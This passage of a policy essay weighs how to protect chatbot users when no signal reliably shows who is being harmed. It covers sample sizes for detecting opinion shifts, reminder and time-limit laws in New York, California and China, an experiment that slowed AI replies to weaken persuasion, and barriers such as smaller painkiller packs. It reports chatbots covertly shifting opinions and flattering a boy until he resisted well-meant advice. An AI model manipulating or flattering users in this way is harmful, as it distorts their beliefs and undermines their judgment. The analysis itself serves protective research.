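Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many people. Many users never discuss the subject, which makes the average shift smaller. If a chatbot moves support by five points among people who talk to it about the election, but only a fifth of its users do, the average shift is one point. Detecting that takes 39,000 people per group, compared with 1,600 for a five-point shift. The eight-week field experiment, with 3,160 people in total, was too small to distinguish a one-point change from none.

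Asking a baseline question reduces the number of people researchers need to survey. If people's first answers have a correlation of 0.8 with their later ones, adjusting for the first answers lets researchers detect a one-point shift with only about 14,000 people per group. But they then have to link each person's two answers, which brings back some of the danger of keeping records.

They could avoid that danger by having each participant toss a coin in private, answer "yes" on heads whatever they believe, and answer truthfully on tails. A "yes" then doesn't prove that the person holds the belief, but the researchers can still estimate overall support. If support rises from 50% to 51%, the share of "yes" answers rises from 75% to 75.5%. Because this difference is half as large, the study needs about 117,000 people per group, three times as many as without the coin.

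Rare harms can require even larger groups. Suppose 0.15% of the comparison group report planning suicide. A study would need about 16,000 people per group to detect a chatbot that doubles that share, and about 1.1 million per group to detect one that raises it by a tenth. Only a very large service could run a comparison that large, and it would have to offer help to anyone who reported such plans.

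The average can also hide a change. If a persuader pushes some users to the left and the same number to the right, overall support stays the same. Researchers can look for this by comparing how widely opinions are spread in the two groups, or by checking whether people on each side moved in the suspected direction.

#### Acting against the persuader

A shift across a group can justify action against a persuader even when nobody knows which users it affected. A regulator could demand to see a chatbot's hidden instructions, or the operator could withdraw the model. Companies already use group results similarly before releasing a model. King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind tests its models with experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues. The company's safety framework includes a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically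 change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world, which is a good reason to also run comparisons among ordinary users.

But the result does not help a guardian find the people who need help. Suppose 51% of 39,000 chatbot users support a candidate, compared with 50% of the comparison group. That is 19,890 supporters instead of 19,500. If the chatbot moved people only toward the candidate, it persuaded 390 of these supporters, about 2%, and their answers look the same as the other supporters' answers.

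The method also needs a persuader with many users. If Anna's acquaintance is one man who writes only to her, there is no group to compare.

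## What protects people when no signal is reliable?

A guardian that can't tell who is coming to harm can still restrict everyone a little through a universal limit, which applies all the time and so needs no signal to start it. Lawmakers have mostly tried time-based limits, requiring companion chatbots to interrupt long conversations with a reminder. The reminders come hours too late to affect a ten-minute political conversation, and there is little evidence that they help in longer ones.

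Limiting how much the persuader can write looks more promising for opinions. In one experiment, restricting an AI to short, slow replies cut its persuasive effect by about 30%, but the same restriction would make a chatbot much less useful. For self-harm and violence, the best-supported protection comes later, from restricting access to the means. It can save lives, but it does not change what the person thinks or feels.

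### What the laws on time require

New York, California and China require companion chatbots to interrupt long conversations. New York's wording is in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), and California's law, SB 243, is in LegiScan's *CA SB243*. China's measures took effect on 15 July 2026, and the law firm City-Yuwa has published a full Japanese translation (2026).

| Law | Who gets the reminder | When | What it tells them |
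|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Every user | At the start, at most once a day, then at least every three hours | They are not talking to a human |
| California | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours | Take a break; the chatbot is not human |
| China | Every user | After every two hours of continuous use | Keep an eye on the time |

An earlier draft of the California bill would have required reminders for every user, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final version requires only that adults be told the chatbot is artificial, and only if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human.

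The full text of the Chinese rule contains two separate duties. If a provider notices signs of dependence, it must display a pop-up explaining that the replies come from an AI. The two-hour reminder applies to everyone, whether or not the provider has noticed anything, so it is the only one of the two duties that is universal and content-blind. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) incorrectly presents this reminder as a response to signs of dependence.

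A user can close any of these reminders and continue the conversation. The Chinese text doesn't define continuous use, so it is unclear whether a ten-minute pause resets the timer. Someone who moves from one app to another after 90 minutes may never see a reminder.

The intervals between reminders are far too long for political persuasion, since a few minutes were enough to shift opinions in the experiments described earlier. The reminders also cover only certain services. China's measures exclude work assistants, educational tools and question-answering services unless they involve sustained emotional interaction, and these are the tools people are likely to use to learn about a ballot measure.

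Very long sessions are a better target for interruptions. Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man who came to believe he had discovered faster-than-light travel, allegedly sent 1,460 messages in two days. If he never stopped for long, a rule that interrupted him every two hours would have done so up to 24 times, though he might have ignored the interruptions.

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York legislator Alex Bores gave a different reason for the reminders. He said that people who know they are talking to an AI still start to treat it as human, and that an interruption disrupts the process of becoming attached to it.

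### Do reminders work?

The best-known figures on a time reminder come from TikTok, which by default showed teenagers a prompt after 60 minutes of use a day. They could dismiss it by entering a passcode. *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (NPR, 2024) describes internal documents that became public through a lawsuit. According to the documents, teenagers' time on the app fell from about 108.5 minutes a day before the prompt to about 107 with it, a drop of 1.4%.

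TikTok's figure covers the whole day, so it is closer to what a limit on exposure time is meant to reduce. OpenAI reports that nearly half of teenage conversations paused or ended within five minutes of its break reminders. That sounds much better than TikTok's result, but a teenager who takes a break can come back later that day.

Reminders that a chatbot is not human could also do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* (2026) that most people who confide in a companion chatbot already know it isn't human, so they learn nothing new from the reminder. For someone who is isolated, it may only draw attention to having no human source of support. The argument is based on earlier research on companion users, and nobody seems to have tested the mandatory reminders on lonely people. A company could do so quite easily by randomly varying the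 wording and asking users about their mood a week later.

### Do stricter limits work?

China has much longer experience with real limits on time, because it has applied them to video games. From November 2019, players under 18 could play online for no more than an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays, and not at all between 10 pm and 8 am. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 pm to 9 pm, on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

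*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined seven billion hours of play from 2.4 billion gamer profiles. The study defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week, and compared the 11 weeks before each change with the 11 weeks after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 limits: profiles with heavy play | 0.77% | 0.88% |
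| 2019 limits: average play per week | 1.64 hours | 1.76 hours |
| 2021 limits: profiles with heavy play | 0.44% | 0.59% |
| 2021 limits: average play per week | 1.29 hours | 1.51 hours |

Play rose slightly after both changes, although the government had wanted it to fall. The limits probably didn't cause the rise, since heavy play rose by at least as much in several other countries around November 2019. Zendle and colleagues also checked whether children had evaded the rules by opening new accounts, and found fewer new installations after the 2019 change. That doesn't rule out children playing on a parent's existing account.

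The main weakness of this evidence is that the records don't separate children from adults. If minors made up a tenth of heavy players in 2019 and the limits stopped all of them, the share of heavy profiles would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.69%. A somewhat larger rise among adults could have hidden that drop.

A survey of children gave more favourable results. In *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025) questioned 2,715 young people with an average age of just under 11. Their reported gaming fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day after the 2021 limits, and 94% said they complied with the rules. Because the children were reporting on whether they had obeyed a law, the true reduction and compliance rate are probably lower.

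Both results may be partly right. The limits may well have led young children who play for an hour a day to cut down, but done little about the heaviest players, who have the most reason to get around them. If so, time limits for chatbots would work worst for the people who most need them. Neither study shows whether children were better off, and a child who plays less may watch more videos instead. Zhou and colleagues call for research on how the limits affect well-being.

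#### The first weeks of China's chatbot rules

China's new measures require a mode for minors that offers time limits. They also ban virtual partners and relatives for anyone under 18. When the rules took effect, a reporter tried several companion apps for Beijing Daily's *New Rules on "AI Companionship" Take Effect* (2026). Zhumengdao limits minors to 40 minutes a day and suggests a rest every 15 minutes. Xingye locks minors out between 10 pm and 6 am. These limits are stricter than any that the three laws set for adults.

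The limits apply only if the app has identified the user as a minor. Zhumengdao, Xingye and a third app, Maoxiang, let the reporter register and start chatting without an immediate identity check. On social media, teenagers were discussing how to register with a parent's identity card.

Even a 40-minute daily limit leaves a teenager plenty of time to be persuaded. It allows almost three conversations of the length typical in the 2026 political experiments.

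### Arguments for and against limiting time

A time limit can protect sleep and leave room for other people, whatever the conversation is about. It puts no user under suspicion, and the guardian doesn't need to know whether Ruth is after the house. Zhong (2026), in *Drawing Safety Boundaries for "AI Companionship"*, describes a boy who chatted with an AI late into the night, lost interest in playing outside and talked less to his family. When another parent warned him that he was standing close to the edge of some steps, he got angry. His mother thought the AI had agreed with him so often that he could no longer recognize when people meant well. A night-time lock would at least have got him to bed, but the AI could have flattered him just as much in the afternoon.

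Yao Rong, an education researcher whom Zhong interviewed, sees reminders and time limits as part of a platform's continuing duty of care while risks build up. But Yao added that displaying pop-ups does not necessarily fulfill that duty. It also matters whether the product's design encourages people to keep talking and become more attached.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the American think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argues against legal time limits. Ambrose recommends that parents set the limits, because families approach technology differently and children have different needs. Ambrose argues that lawmakers are copying social media measures that don't suit chatbots and that cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose also opposes age checks for all users and reliance on warning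 labels, but supports measures aimed at documented dangers, such as conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts.

The objection to age checks is serious for time limits, because a limit that covers only minors forces the operator to find out who is a minor. Two of the apps the Beijing reporter tried asked adults for their name, identity card number and an emergency contact's phone number. People who want to discuss depression or a violent partner may not want to hand over those details first. A limit for everyone avoids the age check, but it also restricts the man at home with a long illness and the woman planning to leave her husband.

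Parental limits help only children whose parents know about the app and configure it. They do nothing for adults, and Anna, Jacob Irwin and Sophie Rottenberg were all adults.

Strict rules can also lead companies to withdraw a service. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that three of China's largest platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, suspended their AI agent features around the time the measures took effect. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, links the decisions by Doubao and Qwen to the approaching deadline. Time reminders are cheap to build, so other duties, such as safety assessments and crisis intervention, are more likely to have deterred the companies. Some teenagers described losing characters they had talked to for a long time, which may hurt a lonely teenager more than a daily limit would.

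On the current evidence, a reminder every two or three hours is easy to implement and mostly harmless, but probably has little effect. For children, a hard limit at night seems easier to justify than a low daily limit, because it at least gives them a chance to sleep. Neither the reminder nor the night limit would do much to stop a chatbot from changing people's opinions.

### Slower and shorter replies

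A limit on the persuader's output works differently, because it reduces how much they can say per minute. Hackenburg and colleagues tested one in their 2026 experiments on AI and expert human persuaders. They first coached 43 of the elite debaters whom AI models had beaten. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In the same experiment, some participants talked to an AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as a debater.

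| | Unrestricted AI | Restricted AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Time before each reply | Under 1 second | 92 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Exchanges per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 | About 5 |
| Change in opinion, in percentage points | About 14 | About 10 | About 10 |

The restriction reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points (margin of error 2.8 to 5.5) and erased its lead over the coached debaters. People didn't leave the conversation any sooner. They spent almost ten minutes waiting for replies, so a guardian that measured exposure time could have recorded a long conversation even though the AI was persuading less than usual.

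Hackenburg and colleagues think the restriction worked because the AI could bring up fewer facts. Participants' ratings fit that explanation. Their ratings for the strength of the arguments and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings for feeling understood and enjoying the chat. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters did equally well with fewer than half as many. The researchers also imposed brevity and delay together, so it is unclear which did more.

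About 70% of the effect remained. Limiting an AI to the persuasiveness of a well-prepared debating champion is a real reduction, but most people would still lose an argument to it.

#### Enforcing the limit

The researchers found that they could not simply tell the models to write 51 words, the target they had taken from the debaters. Some models regularly wrote more and others less. They therefore adjusted the instruction every day, using this formula:

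next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations they had already collected. If the model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, the next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. The final average was still 55 words.

That is good enough for an experiment, but a guardian would need a limit that the persuader can't exceed. The guardian could hold back each message until enough time had passed and reject any that were too long. It would also have to limit words per minute, because the persuader could otherwise split a long argument into short messages. At 51 words every 92 seconds, that limit would be about 33 words a minute.

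The guardian needs control of the channel to do this. A chatbot's operator has that control, and the maker of a phone's operating system or a messaging app might, but a bank or a worried sister does not. An operator that wants to persuade its own users has no reason to slow its chatbot down unless a law requires it. A persuader on a restricted app can also suggest moving to another app or talking on the phone.

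#### What the limit would cost

A guardian that doesn't read the conversation has to slow down everything. A 500-word explanation of a tax form would arrive in ten pieces over about 15 minutes. Programmers would find the chatbot nearly useless. The restriction would also weaken helpful persuasion, such as the conversations in which an AI used specific evidence to talk people out of conspiracy theories.

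The operator could apply the limit only to political conversations, where its drawbacks would be much smaller, but then a program would have to read the text to recognize the topic. Applying it only to companion apps would keep it content-blind, but people use those apps mostly for company, and there is little reason to think that fewer facts would protect them.

Participants rated the restricted AI as more human than the unrestricted one, by 7.5 points out of 100, which suggests a risk. Anna's acquaintance made her doubt Ruth by asking short questions and waiting for her to supply the examples, and he never needed 294 words to do it. A slower chatbot that seems more human might be better at this, although nobody has tested it.

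The limit would also not stop the kind of secret persuasion that Velez and colleagues studied. Their chatbot's remarks on basic income were short enough to fit into one or two restricted replies, so slowing the chatbot down would hardly have changed what people read.

### Barriers at a later act

Some persuasion harms lead to an observable act much later, and a barrier at that point can protect people even if nobody noticed the persuasion. It resembles the bank's hold on Anna's payment, except that it applies to every customer without anyone having to suspect anything.

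In 1998 Britain restricted the number of tablets in a pack of a common painkiller. Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes*, compared suicides and similar deaths in England and Wales over the next 11 years with the number expected from the earlier trend. They estimated 17 fewer deaths every three months, with an uncertainty range of nine to 25, which amounts to a fall of 43%, or 765 fewer deaths in all.

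Other researchers doubted that the smaller packs had caused the fall in deaths. In *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations* (2007), Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed found that deaths involving other drugs and suicides not involving drugs had fallen at about the same time, so something other than pack size might have reduced them all. Hawton and colleagues later adjusted for these wider trends and found that most of the fall remained. A comparison over time can't settle the question completely, but this evidence is better than the evidence for any of the time reminders.

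The restriction probably helps because many suicidal crises pass. A person who can't act at once may feel differently the next day, or someone else may have time to step in. Other customers lose little, since at worst they have to go to the shop more often.

Waiting periods for handguns work on the same principle. In *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (2017), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin compared American states as their laws changed between 1970 and 2014. They estimated that a waiting period of a few days reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%, depending on which other factors they took into account.

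Here, too, researchers disagree about the size of the effect. In *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018) found that gun suicides fell by about 3%. They found no significant rise in other suicides, which suggests that people did not simply turn to something else. They also found no effect on homicides. Ludwig and Cook (2000) had earlier found, in *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act*, fewer gun suicides among people aged 55 and over, but no detectable fall in suicides or homicides overall. Studies fairly consistently show a fall in gun suicides, while the results for homicides depend heavily on the research method. Even on the highest estimate, about nine in ten gun suicides would still happen, partly because a waiting period can't affect someone who already owns a gun.

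#### Which harms meet a barrier

| Harm | Later act where a barrier is possible | What remains if the barrier works |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm ideation | Obtaining the means | The thoughts and the despair |
| Radicalization | Buying a weapon | The beliefs, and any influence on other people |
| Lost trust | Changing a will or moving money | The broken relationship |
| Changed vote | None that a democracy could accept | The changed vote |

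For self-harm, the barrier protects only against death. None of these studies measured whether people had fewer suicidal thoughts, and there is no reason to expect that they did. If a chatbot has convinced someone that nobody would miss them, they still believe it when the shop sells them a smaller pack. Other people can help them because they are alive, but somebody still has to notice that they need it.

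A short delay helps less with violence planned long in advance. Jaswant Singh Chail bought his crossbow 46 days before he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle, so he would have outlasted a wait of a few days. A delay also would not affect the many people with extremist beliefs who never try to buy a weapon.

Barriers protect even less against lost trust and changed votes. A compulsory wait before Anna changes her will might save Ruth's inheritance, but not her relationship with Anna. Delaying a ballot would do more damage than the persuasion.

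### Check-ins and alerts

Mild responses, such as asking a user how they are doing or offering to contact a friend, can provide some protection when no signal is reliable, because they can be worthwhile even if most flags are wrong.

There is some evidence that a small gesture can help people already known to be at high risk. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention*, Motto and Bostrom (2001) followed 843 people who had been hospitalized for depression or suicidal thoughts and had refused further treatment. Staff sent half of them a short, friendly letter several times a year and asked for nothing in return. In the first two years, fewer people died by suicide in the group that received letters than in the group that did not. But these letters came from people who had met the patients. An automatic message to a million users, nearly all of whom are fine, may have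 no such effect.

Current laws mostly tie these responses to the content of the conversation. New York requires companion chatbots to look for expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. Under China's measures, if a user shows extreme mood swings, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly in mortal danger, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must step in and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact.

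The Chinese rule requires users to name such a contact when they register, whereas OpenAI's trusted contact is voluntary. A compulsory contact covers people who would otherwise keep putting off choosing one. But it also forces people to name someone even when they have nobody safe to name, such as someone with a violent partner. A voluntary contact whom the user can change at any time seems safer, particularly if the signal behind the alert is weak.

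These responses may also fail to start when they are needed. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, the group behind the disputed test of alerts to parents, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that the chatbot had not reliably directed teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional in conversations about suicide, eating disorders and a loss of touch with reality. These failures occurred even though ChatGPT could read every word of the conversations. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a law requiring companies to test for such failures before release and publish the results.

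A content-blind check-in would be easy to start reliably, since a program only has to count hours or messages, but getting people to respond is harder. When the Beijing reporter claimed to be 13 while talking to a chatbot on Maoxiang, the app displayed a warning about risks to minors. The reporter closed it and could keep chatting.
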